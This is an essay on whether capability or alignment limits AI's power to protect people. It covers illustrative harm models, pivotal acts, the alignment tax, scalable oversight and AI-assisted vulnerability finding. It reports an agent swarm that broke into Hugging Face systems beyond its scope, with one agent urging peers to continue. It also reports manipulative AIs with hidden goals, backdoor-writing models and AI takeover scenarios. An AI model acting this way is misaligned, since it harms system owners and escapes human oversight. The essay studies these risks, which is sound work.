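# Capability and Alignment as Limits on AI's Power to Protect People

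## What does it mean for capability or alignment to be the binding constraint?

Artificial intelligence can protect people by helping to find a cure, spotting a flaw in a hospital's software before a criminal does, or monitoring another AI system. In each case, the system needs the ability to do the job, which researchers call *capability*. It must also act on behalf of the people who rely on it, which they call *alignment*.

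An AI system can easily have capability or alignment without the other. A diagnostic system may do exactly what its doctors ask and still miss a tumour because it is not good enough at reading scans. Another may read scans better than any radiologist but report whatever earned it a high score in training. People who work on AI safety disagree about which failure is more worrying, and the answer affects policy. Delay means losing lives that a more capable system could have saved if protective AI is mostly too weak, but if it is mostly misaligned, each gain in capability adds to the danger.

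### Capability, alignment and intent

Capability is what an AI system can do when it tries, across tasks and against opposition. Guarding a server that nobody attacks does little to show that a program could stop an attack. Alignment is how reliably a system acts as the people it serves intend, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. A system that behaves well only while someone is checking is poorly aligned, even if it has no record of misbehavior. A misaligned AI pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend.

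This notion of alignment is close to the one in the researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano gives the example of a human assistant who goes out to buy apples, believing the boss likes them, when the boss really prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, and knowing more about the boss would make the assistant better at the job without making them more aligned. So a well-meaning system that fails out of ignorance lacks capability. The distinction between capability and alignment is less clear for very weak systems, since Christiano concedes that it may be meaningless to ask whether an assistant is aligned with someone it cannot even recognise. Some rival definitions also blur the distinction for more capable systems, because they count success as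 well as effort.

Alignment was the binding constraint in a 2026 incident that more knowledge would not have prevented. A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked for an attack. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one of the agents, which wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but then that the task was impossible, that its peers were doing the same, and that they should continue. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and classed it as misalignment.

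Doing what people intend is a narrower aim than doing good. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, treats instructions, intentions and values as different targets, and points out that an intention may be faulty even when it is clearly expressed. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes a similar point about preferences, which can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. Following users' intentions also leaves open how to treat people who don't use the system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of online services that spread misinformation while pursuing users' clicks, and asks whose well-being should count.

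The argument over scarcity mostly concerns alignment with intent. An AI that faithfully serves a terrorist is aligned in this sense. Even if every AI were aligned this way, people would still need protection, because some of those the AIs serve mean harm.

Großmann warns that unless people specify the intention in advance, they can later call almost any bad result "unintended", and therefore misalignment. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The AI did well by the intentions and knowledge of that year. But if Transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged only by consequences would have to call the AI misaligned. Anyone who reasons this way will always conclude that alignment was the problem.

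### What the protection is against

Disease and accidents are the simplest case, since no opponent plans around the defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (Amodei, 2026). Supervision is also comparatively easy, because doctors can test a drug on volunteers before giving it to everyone, and a careful trial can catch a bad drug whether or not the AI that designed it is aligned.

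Human attackers are harder to defend against because they adapt and can also use AI. In slides for a talk on *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones imagines someone using a chatbot to design a virus that is deadlier than Ebola and causes no symptoms for three months. How capable a defender needs to be depends on how capable the attacker is, so a capability that was enough last year may not be enough now.

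The remaining danger is other AI systems that are misaligned or misused by people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. How capable such a defensive system would have to be is a separate question. People would probably have to trust it more than a system that designs drugs, because a defensive system that must wait for human approval at each step may be too slow to stop another AI.

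### Binding constraints

A binding constraint, an idea from the economics of growth, is the factor whose improvement would raise the result most, while improving the others would do little. If a restaurant has ten cooks and one stove, the stove is the binding constraint, and the restaurant gains nothing by hiring an eleventh cook.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, built a method for poor countries on this idea. Reformers usually have a long list of things to fix and little political capital. The economists advise them to start with the obstacle whose removal would bring the largest gain, rather than whatever looks worst. Abolishing a terrible tax on foreign borrowing, for example, may change almost nothing if a country's firms see no investments worth borrowing for. Likewise, an AI system could be badly aligned without alignment being the binding constraint. One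 example is a chess program with no regard for human welfare, because it can do nothing but play chess.

Asking people about their problems may not reveal the binding constraint. In *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, World Bank blogger Ryan Hahn repeats Hausmann's example of the Sahara, where camels thrive and hippopotamuses are scarce, which suggests that water limits animal life there. Rodrik used the example to question surveys that ask successful firms about their main problems, because the firms that survive are the ones that cope with the shortage. Hahn was not convinced, and thought that a camel would still worry about water. Rodrik's doubt also applies to asking today's AI users what they lack. Most will name something the system cannot yet do, but it already works tolerably well for them, so their complaints may reveal little about how a much stronger system would behave.

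### A bottleneck model

Two small formulas make the disagreement easier to see. Both are illustrations, with invented numbers, and nobody has measured either quantity on such a scale. Let *c* stand for capability and *a* for alignment, each between 0 and 1. The bottleneck model is

protection = min(*c*, *a*),

that is, protection equals whichever of the two is smaller.

A weak but trustworthy system with *c* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.9 provides protection of 0.3. Perfect alignment would leave protection at 0.3, while increasing capability to 0.5 would raise it to 0.5, so capability is the binding constraint. If instead *c* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.3, protection is again 0.3, but only better alignment can raise it.

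Economists use similar formulas. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, which they call weak links. If every task but one reached infinite output, total output would still only equal the output of the remaining task. In their model, adding more of a plentiful input usually helps a little. The bottleneck model is the extreme case, in which it does not help at all.

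### When a stronger system does harm

The bottleneck model can't represent harm, because the worst result it allows is zero. A powerful system with no alignment therefore scores the same as one that is switched off. In practice, a strong misaligned system can leave people far worse off, whereas a weak aligned one does too little and leaves them roughly where they were. Amodei makes this point about the Hugging Face attack, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In Amodei's view, a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have been catastrophic, and within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

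A harm model has to allow for results below zero. One version is

*V* = *a·c* − (1 − *a*)·10*c*².

*V* is the net value of the system to the people it should protect. The first term is the good it does, which needs both capability and alignment. The second is the damage, which grows with misalignment and with the square of capability. One possible reason for the square is that serious damage takes both the ability to do it and the ability to keep others from stopping it. The 10 sets how heavily harm weighs against help.

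| Alignment | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.45 | *c* = 0.9 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.3 | −0.04 | −0.54 | −1.28 | −5.40 | −6.70 |
| *a* = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |
| *a* = 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

When alignment *a* is 0.9, value rises with capability *c* until *c* = 0.45, then declines, and becomes negative once *c* passes 0.9. When *a* is 0.99, value rises over the whole range of *c*. The binding constraint therefore depends on the system's current capability and alignment. At *a* = 0.9, a small increase in capability adds more value than an equal increase in alignment until *c* reaches about 0.19. Beyond that point alignment adds more, and once *c* passes 0.45, extra capability reduces value.

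The two formulas can also imply different priorities for the same system. At *c* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.9, only improving capability helps in the bottleneck model. In the harm model, adding 0.1 to capability raises *V* by 0.02, while adding 0.1 to alignment raises it by 0.12. This comparison assumes that the two increases are equally hard to achieve, and no one knows whether they are. Much of the dispute may be due to people having different models in mind.

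The result also depends on the number used for the damage from a failure. If it is 10, more capability helps at every level only when alignment (*a*) exceeds about 0.95. If it is 2, more capability helps at every level even when *a* = 0.9. So two people who agree on how well aligned AI is can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how much damage a failure would do.

Jones offers an economic reason to put the weight on the high side. In an essay also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI and may speed up its risks. A new medicine must be discovered, tested, manufactured and delivered before it helps anyone, and one slow step holds up the rest. An attacker needs to break only one link to cause harm, just as the failure of a rubber seal was enough to destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*.

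Removing one obstacle while another stays in place can do net harm. Hausmann and colleagues knew this problem from trade policy. Suppose tariffs protect both a finished product and its parts. Abolishing only the tariff on parts makes the finished product even more profitable, which draws more resources into an industry that protection had already made too large. If that distortion is severe, the country ends up poorer. Adding capability to a badly aligned system would be another example of the same problem.

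### Evidence for the rise and fall

An invented formula proves nothing about AI, but the same shape appears in a model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the model, a person cares about many features of the world and gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can eventually get more of the listed features only by reducing the others. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only two of them in the algorithm's goal. Whichever two they pick, total value rises at first, levels off, then falls until the designers are worse off than when they began.

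Their theorem is stronger. If no feature can become extreme while the person stays content, and a neglected feature can fall far enough, then any fixed, incomplete goal eventually leads to an arbitrarily large loss. But a person who revises the goal at regular intervals can keep gaining. In their model, the time the robot spends optimising grows, and this matches *c* only loosely. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that found the pattern in practice. Stronger optimisation of an imperfect reward first improved true performance and then reduced it.

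Whether the fall happens depends on the errors in the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often extreme errors occur with how often extremely good results do. If extreme errors are rare enough, pushing harder on the stated goal keeps improving results. If they are more common, pushing harder stops helping, and if they are more common still, it does harm. This is roughly the difference between the rows for 0.99 and 0.9 in the table.

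*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a case where a small error in the goal makes an agent fail completely. This counts against the harm model, or at least against its smoothness, because the formula makes a small misalignment a small problem until capability is high. The agent can either reach a final goal, which brings a large reward followed by a very long time in an ordinary state, or stay at a halfway point that is useful only as a step towards the goal. If the designer mistakenly credits the halfway point with a twentieth of the final reward, the agent scores best by staying there for ever, and it never delivers what the designer wanted. A goal that looks 95 per cent right may therefore be worth much less than *a* = 0.95 would suggest.

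Scale has the same effect. Großmann notes that even rare failures can accumulate. A system that goes wrong once in ten thousand actions will go wrong about a hundred times in a million.

### Capability is many quantities

Both formulas represent capability as a single number, but real systems are uneven. A program can play chess better than any human and be unable to plan a shopping trip. The task models of Jones and Tonetti are a better guide because they treat each task separately, and the weakest task limits the total. By that logic, an AI that is brilliant at designing vaccines but hopeless at running trials can help end an epidemic only as much as its trials allow.

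Harm may depend more on a system's strongest skill than on its weakest. Jones's example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which a criminal could use to hack the financial system or a virology lab even if it excelled at nothing else. So the *c* in the first term of the harm model may lie near the system's weakest relevant skill, and the *c* in the second near its strongest. If *a* is 0.9, the weakest skill is 0.3 and the strongest is 0.9, then *V* is 0.27 − 0.81, or −0.54. A system with 0.3 in every skill would have scored 0.18. This overstates the point somewhat, because most attacks are also chains of steps that can fail. But it explains how people can disagree about whether the same system is too weak to be much help or too strong to be safe.

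### The main positions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, holds that alignment is scarcer than capability. Großmann quotes its view that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment. On this view, today's systems are tolerable mainly because they are weak, so making them more capable removes people's main protection.

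The argument that capability is scarcer starts from the people who are dying now of things that no existing system can prevent. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) quantifies a related trade-off between economic growth and the risk of extinction. He also gave a talk that year, and a summary from the Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series, reports that a planner becomes much more willing to risk extinction if AI also lengthens lives. Jones does not conclude from this that safety can wait. In his 2026 slides, he calculates that a person who values their life at $10 million should pay $100,000, more than a year's income per head in the United States, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. He also asks whether the world is massively underinvesting in reducing the risk of extinction.

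Others think capability and alignment must advance together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier warnings that better optimisation will amplify the harms of AI unless there is matching progress in specifying goals. Amodei wants companies to slow capability growth so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He rejects a full stop, partly because the benefits would be lost and partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

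Großmann doubts that either capability or alignment determines the outcome. Systems that are each well aligned can still cause harm collectively, much as sensible drivers can form a traffic jam. The harm may come from competition between the systems or from how institutions respond. If that is right, a third constraint lies in politics and institutions, and it could bind even when *c* and *a* are both close to 1.

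## How capable must an aligned AI be to stop a dangerous one?

Stopping another AI is probably the hardest protective job an AI could have, because the opponent can plan, hide and adapt. If a fairly weak AI could do it, people could be protected before anyone built a dangerous system, and they would not need to trust the weak AI much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that no AI is both weak enough to be safe without alignment and strong enough for the job.

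### The weak pivotal act argument

Yudkowsky's argument starts with competition between developers. He expected that about two years after one of them could build an AI able to destroy the world, five others could too, because the chips are widespread and algorithms keep improving. Even if the leaders all held back, weaker groups would catch up. Building a harmless AI therefore does not make the world safe. Yudkowsky gives the example of a sponge, which is harmless but does not stop a rival from building a fatal AI six months later.

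Somebody therefore has to perform a *pivotal act*, an action that durably prevents anyone from building a misaligned AI able to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky's standard example is burning every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. He does not recommend this, and chose it because it would take slightly more power than he thinks is needed.

A weak pivotal act would be one that an AI could perform while too weak to threaten anyone. Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists. People today cannot stop their rivals from building AI, because the rivals are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. An AI would have to find a way to stop them that its makers could not find. The ability to find it would also be useful for other ends, just as software that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. An AI strong enough to protect the world would therefore be strong enough to destroy it,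 and only alignment would prevent that.

An AI capable of stopping a dangerous one would have to be aligned on the first try. Developers can safely train and test only systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then hope that the lessons carry over to one that could. If they don't, nobody survives to fix the mistake. Yudkowsky would accept a system that stopped dangerous AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

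The point about the sponge is hard to dispute. It is less certain that every AI must be either too weak to help or too dangerous to use. People cannot perform a pivotal act today, so one must take more than present human ability, but an AI could exceed that ability in a useful way and still be unable to kill everyone. Yudkowsky also says that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and found none, which is some evidence for his view. But they were looking for one decisive act by one system, and protection might come from many smaller measures.

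### Protection without a single decisive act

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects protection to come from many copies of a safe AI of roughly human level. In his account, cautious developers build this AI and use the copies to do alignment research, produce evidence of danger that persuades careless developers, and help enforce safety standards. If the cautious side starts with a small advantage, it can compound, and no single system has to do anything as drastic as burning the world's GPUs.

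Karnofsky's plan also depends on alignment, because a large population of human-level AIs would be dangerous if misaligned. It is therefore not the weak pivotal act that Yudkowsky could not find. But it first requires aligning AIs whose work supervisors can still hope to check. Karnofsky thinks aligning them could turn out to be trivial or extremely hard. The plan also needs time between human-level AI and something far more capable, and he accepts that the gap may be only months. The AIs could still do a great deal of work in that time.

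If Karnofsky's cautious developers relied on many AI systems, they would also have to align the group as a whole, as well as each system in it. Großmann cites work by Shen and colleagues (2026) in which organisations of several AI agents became better at achieving their goals but less aligned.

Law could also take the place of a pivotal act. Otto Barten (2023), in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, observes that the leading companies do not seem to be planning one, so even if a company aligned a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), governments would still have to keep everyone else from building a dangerous one. Rules strong enough for that could bind the leading companies too. If those rules lasted, they would prevent extinction without anyone having solved alignment, and no protective AI would be needed.

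The main weakness of such rules is that they may not last. Yudkowsky thinks an agreement to hold back only delays the danger unless progress in both chips and software almost completely stops worldwide. A reader of Barten's post raised a different worry, that a state able to enforce a permanent ban could also crush dissent. Barten expects much less harm, with some industries and researchers losing freedoms they would like to keep.

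In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) rejects the assumption that a single misaligned superintelligence would be fatal. In his view, the damage it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea, for example, has more than 50 nuclear bombs and might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak suggests measuring intelligence roughly by computing power and comparing the shares held by attackers, defenders and people who just want to make money. He expects the present order to hold as long as the defenders' share is much larger than the attackers'. Attacks may also become disproportionately harder as they grow, since killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing them in many small attacks.

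Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied by citing mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. Greenblatt guessed that about fifty experts trying to do as much damage as possible could make them and kill most of humanity. A commenter in the same discussion replied that the task was too hard and predicted that defenders could eventually counter such microbes. Another critic pointed out that a defence may be possible in principle but still out of reach. For example, no amount of money would have stopped an asteroid in 1825. If AI produces several such dangers within a few years, defenders have to be ready for each one in time.

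A more serious problem for Barak's argument is that the most powerful AIs may be copies of one system. Countries and people differ, so they rarely all turn hostile together. But if the copied system is misaligned, the attackers could suddenly gain computing power that the defenders had counted as their own. Barak's argument therefore still depends on alignment, though it requires aligning only the great majority of powerful AIs, weighted by computing power, rather than all of them.

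### Does a defender need the attacker's skills?

More resources may not help a defender that lacks the right abilities. According to *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, an AI needs broadly all the kinds of capability that misaligned AI systems have in order to hold them off indefinitely. It might need more or less of a given skill than they do, and it might need some skills they can do without. For example, police who face armed terrorists must be able to track suspects as well as shoot.

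Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge and skill. A hacker and a security engineer both have to understand operating systems and networks and search them for weak points. Even when an army is far larger than the guerrilla force it fights, small groups from each side can meet on even terms, and both need marksmanship and tactics. If this holds in general, weak AI can't defend against strong AI, which is close to Yudkowsky's conclusion.

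The thesis fails where a defender can rule out a whole class of attacks without knowing the individual attacks. A defender has to make sure a program has no vulnerabilities, because an attacker needs only one. Checking for them one by one takes a hacker's skills, but proving mathematically that a program cannot misbehave in certain ways takes quite different skills. The team behind seL4, the core of a small operating system, produced such a proof.

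It is unclear how many dangers allow this kind of defence. An airtight barrier keeps out even newly designed germs, however intelligent their designer, but no one has a comparable barrier against persuasion. The symmetry thesis is probably too strong for software and disease, where general precautions exist, and closer to the truth for manipulation and military planning.

### Strategy-stealing

The symmetry thesis sets a minimum for a defender's capability. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to think this minimum is enough. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move is never a disadvantage. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow the same strategy and win too. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

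Christiano applies this idea to AI. He assumes that people with aligned AI could do whatever a misaligned AI with similar resources could do to gain influence over the long-term future, and could decide later how to use that influence. If this is true, an aligned side that starts with 70 per cent of the world's resources should end up with roughly 70 per cent of the influence, without having to be cleverer than its rivals.

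The proof relies on exact symmetry, which the real world lacks. Both sides would have to pursue much the same intermediate goals, such as getting money and computing power, and be about equally good at turning resources into more power. Destruction breaks this symmetry because a misaligned AI might be willing to release a deadly pandemic. People need to survive, so they would gain nothing by doing the same. They would have to prevent the pandemic, which is a different task from causing one.

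Alignment may also break the symmetry. Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will struggle to compete with one that single-mindedly pursues a long-term goal. The aligned AI has no such goal of its own, so it can't find a good strategy by the same procedure as its rival. Its users may also refuse to approve the best strategy if it is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that good plans for shaping the distant future should translate into plans for gaining flexible influence. Dai's objection seems strongest when events move fast, because the AI then has little time to explain a plan to people.

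### The alignment tax

Making a system aligned may cost its developer capability, money or time. Researchers call this cost the *alignment tax*. Suppose the aligned side holds 70 of the world's 100 units of resources and the misaligned side holds 30. The tax reduces what the aligned side can actually use:

| Alignment tax | Aligned side | Misaligned side | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 30 | 70% |
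| 20% | 56 | 30 | 65% |
| 57% | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 60% | 28 | 30 | 48% |

The aligned side keeps its majority fairly easily under a tax of 20 per cent but loses it under a tax of 60 per cent. In general, the aligned side stays ahead as long as the tax is below 2 − 1/*s*, where *s* is its starting share. The limit is almost 89 per cent when *s* = 0.9, but only 18 per cent when *s* = 0.55.

An aligned AI may need a large lead to stop a dangerous one, or no lead at all, depending on the offence–defence balance, which is how much effort defending takes compared with attacking. If each unit of attack takes two units of defence to stop, the aligned side needs 60 units against an opponent with 30. A 20 per cent tax reduces its 70 units to 56, so it loses despite having almost twice its opponent's resources. If defending takes half as much effort as attacking, it needs only 15 units and can survive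 even the 60 per cent tax, which leaves it with 28.

The table also treats the tax as a one-time loss, but a tax on growth is worse. Suppose both sides reinvest everything, and the misaligned side doubles its resources each period while the aligned side, growing a fifth more slowly, adds 80 per cent. The aligned side's lead of 70 to 30 almost disappears after eight periods, and the misaligned side pulls ahead in the ninth. That gives people most of a century to reduce the tax if a period is a decade, but less than a year if it is a month.

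Nobody knows how large the alignment tax will be for an AI that could take over the world. Karnofsky thinks a technique that has a small tax and still works on AIs far more capable than humans is possible but unlikely to arrive soon. Such a technique would help the aligned side more than a modest increase in its starting share.

### Weaker systems supervising stronger ones

This would matter less if a weak but trustworthy system could control a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested language models in four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. The scores use the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven.

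The team then estimated how often people could successfully oversee a system rated 400 points above their trusted one:

| Game | The overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
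| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would score 50 per cent in Debate, so the overseer barely beat chance there, even though its success rate was much higher than in the other games. In those, it usually lost. The rates fall further as the gap widens. For comparison, American regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below one in ten thousand a year.

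These figures are projections from fitted curves, based on the assumption that people can oversee AI in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. Five independent stages that each succeed 90 per cent of the time will all succeed only 59 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues measured single stages and calculated the rest, so they could not tell whether an error at one stage makes an error at the next more likely.

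The games were also simple, and the models misbehaved because the researchers told them to. In Backdoor Code, stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the overseer than those from weaker models. This is mildly reassuring about the models of early 2025, but the backdoors were often obvious to humans, and a real attacker could spread one across many files.

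Weaker overseers have since done better at narrower jobs. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, while talking to an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. The manipulative AI achieved its goal 65.4 per cent of the time. When a weaker "warden" model read the conversation and privately warned the user, the rate fell to 30.4 per cent. In simulations with 14 kinds of decision, wardens cut the rate from 34.7 to 12.3 per cent, and even wardens much less capable than the manipulator helped.

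The warden had an easier task than the manipulator because it only had to notice that something was wrong, and the user then made the final choice. It also raised false alarms, and people dealing with an honest AI became 8.6 percentage points less likely to choose correctly. Even with a warden, the manipulator succeeded almost a third of the time. That is a large improvement for someone choosing an investment, but it would poorly protect someone deciding whether to release a dangerous AI from confinement.

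Debate can help a weak judge draw on a stronger model's abilities. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer coding and logic problems and a weaker model judge the answers. In three of five pairings, the judge was clearly more accurate with a critic added than when it heard only from the model that gave the answer. One of these judges, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles by itself, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5 per cent. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers.

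In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. So the judge could be weak, but only if the critic was stronger and the judge was capable enough to check the critic's claims. This fits the symmetry thesis better than it first appears, since the supervising side as a whole was not weak.

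*ReplayRCA* (2026) tested supervisors that watch AI agents at work and step in before they do damage. A small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did about as well as the best supervisor in the test. It also did the most reasoning at each checkpoint, which suggests more reasoning can partly make up for a smaller model. But every failing run came from the three weaker agents, so the test is poor evidence about supervising stronger agents.

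In theory, the gaps can be much larger. If a debate can run for more rounds as problems get bigger, a judge with modest computing power can check answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that this result is about checking answers and doesn't address whether a model in training will learn to give the right ones. Großmann, however, cites a discouraging proof by Ball and colleagues (2026), who constructed language models whose harmful prompts look the same as harmless ones to any efficient filter. Such worst cases may never arise in practice, but they rule out an efficient filter that works on every possible model.

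Practice lags behind both the experiments and the theory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight methods in production. Companies have begun to apply a related approach, AI control, which tries to limit the harm an AI can do even if it works against its supervisors. Nobody has yet shown that these controls would make a powerful misaligned AI safe to deploy. Weaker systems can already catch mistakes and some manipulation, but there is no good evidence that they can contain a much stronger system that is trying to beat them.

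### Why aligning one AI may not be enough

Even if a developer overcomes all these difficulties and builds a powerful AI that does exactly what its owners intend, other people can still build their own. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) expects the first such AIs to follow orders, partly because the people in charge of them like power. If nobody performs a pivotal act, more and more people will own an AI that can improve itself. Sooner or later one of them will tell it to hide, build up its strength and attack. Herd thinks whoever does this first will probably win.

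Herd compares the situation to a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but anyone who waits risks losing everything. A commenter objected that if the first attack wins outright, a pivotal act must be feasible too, and well-meaning people could perform it early. Herd agreed that the same capabilities serve both purposes, but feared that decent people would hesitate longest before risking mass destruction. He thinks a handful of governments with such AIs might coexist for a while, as nine nuclear powers have so far.

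How bad this would be depends on the technology. Herd quotes Eli Tyre, another writer on AI conflict, who thinks a pivotal act is necessary if the decisive weapons favour the attacker or the more intelligent side and someone can develop them cheaply or in secret. When weapons need huge, visible factories, governments have time to respond. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, likewise thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence gives people and how easy it makes dangerous technologies to create, whether or not any AI escapes control.

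The law may also keep a defensive AI from acting. A security company can protect its clients' computers, but it generally may not break into somebody else's, even to shut down a dangerous program. Police usually need a crime before they can act, and their authority stops at the border. An army that destroys a data centre abroad may start a war. A misaligned AI can ignore these limits and steal money, take over servers and bribe people. If it instead gained power by lawful persuasion and purchases, the police might never have grounds to intervene. The owner of a dangerous AI might also refuse to switch it off, because they do not believe it is dangerous or because they want it to win.

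These limits act like an alignment tax that better training cannot remove, because obeying the law is part of what the owners want. But acting lawfully also lets a defensive AI work openly with the authorities, hire people and earn public trust. Legislators could give it wider powers, though an AI with permission to break into any computer would itself be a threat to the public. Barten concludes that only a state could lawfully stop others from building dangerous AI, and only if regulation were already in place.

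The best case against Barten was a reader's argument that an aligned AI with a head start could make later rivals harmless. It could expand industry, even into space, until no newcomer could match its resources. It could find and fix software flaws before attackers found them, and protect people from engineered diseases with barriers, detection and sterilisation. If a technology let a small group destroy a much larger civilisation, the larger civilisation would probably discover it first and could enforce a ban.

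Barten answered that an AI aligned with people would have to wait for their consent, while a misaligned rival would not. Most people would be frightened by an AI building an industrial empire in space, even if its makers kept calling it safe, and would want to restrain it. In a democracy, persuading them could take a long time.

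## What limits AI defences in practice?

Cybersecurity is a good test of Amodei's prediction that AI will be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI, because attackers and defenders already use AI there on a large scale and several organisations count the results. During 2026, AI became extremely good at finding weaknesses in software. Attackers exploited few of them, but people fixed them much more slowly than AI found them.

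### Many flaws, few attacks

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to steal data or take over a computer. Researchers list published vulnerabilities in a public catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German news site about AI, reports that the 2026 total passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A researcher at VulnCheck, the security company that made the 2026 count, attributes most of the new entries to AI-assisted searches. VulnCheck also finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of vulnerabilities, and that this share has stayed roughly constant.

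Some of the increase in published flaws comes from better record-keeping. GitHub and VulnCheck expanded their cataloguing and added old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. The people who run Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, never divide exploited flaws by published ones, because more organisations can now add to the catalogue, which raises only the number of published flaws.

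If the total number of flaws doubled and attackers exploited the same share, the number of exploited flaws would also double. Other counts show a smaller increase. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose by 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose by 37 per cent. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in the whole of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds per month. Attacks are therefore increasing, but probably more slowly than discoveries.

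The low share is only weak evidence about what a powerful misaligned AI would do. Criminals need just a few good ways into a system and have limited time to develop others. An AI that could easily turn flaws into working attacks might exploit many more of them.

### Finding faster than fixing

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, exceeding its previous record of 1,261 for a full year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, compared with an average of about 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix them. Attackers were already using only one of the October flaws and one of the November flaws when the fixes came out.

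A rich company that fixes its own code can speed up its repairs more than tenfold within a year. Its customers still have to test and install the updates, and Krebs reports warnings that such large batches are straining corporate security teams.

Open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, is harder to repair quickly because volunteers maintain much of it. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so they could search important software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported after the first month that security was now limited by verifying, reporting and repairing flaws rather than by finding them. Some maintainers had asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

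Anthropic publishes running totals for its open-source work. The table compares the May figures, some of which Openwall (2026) preserves, with those that Anthropic (2026) gave in November:

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
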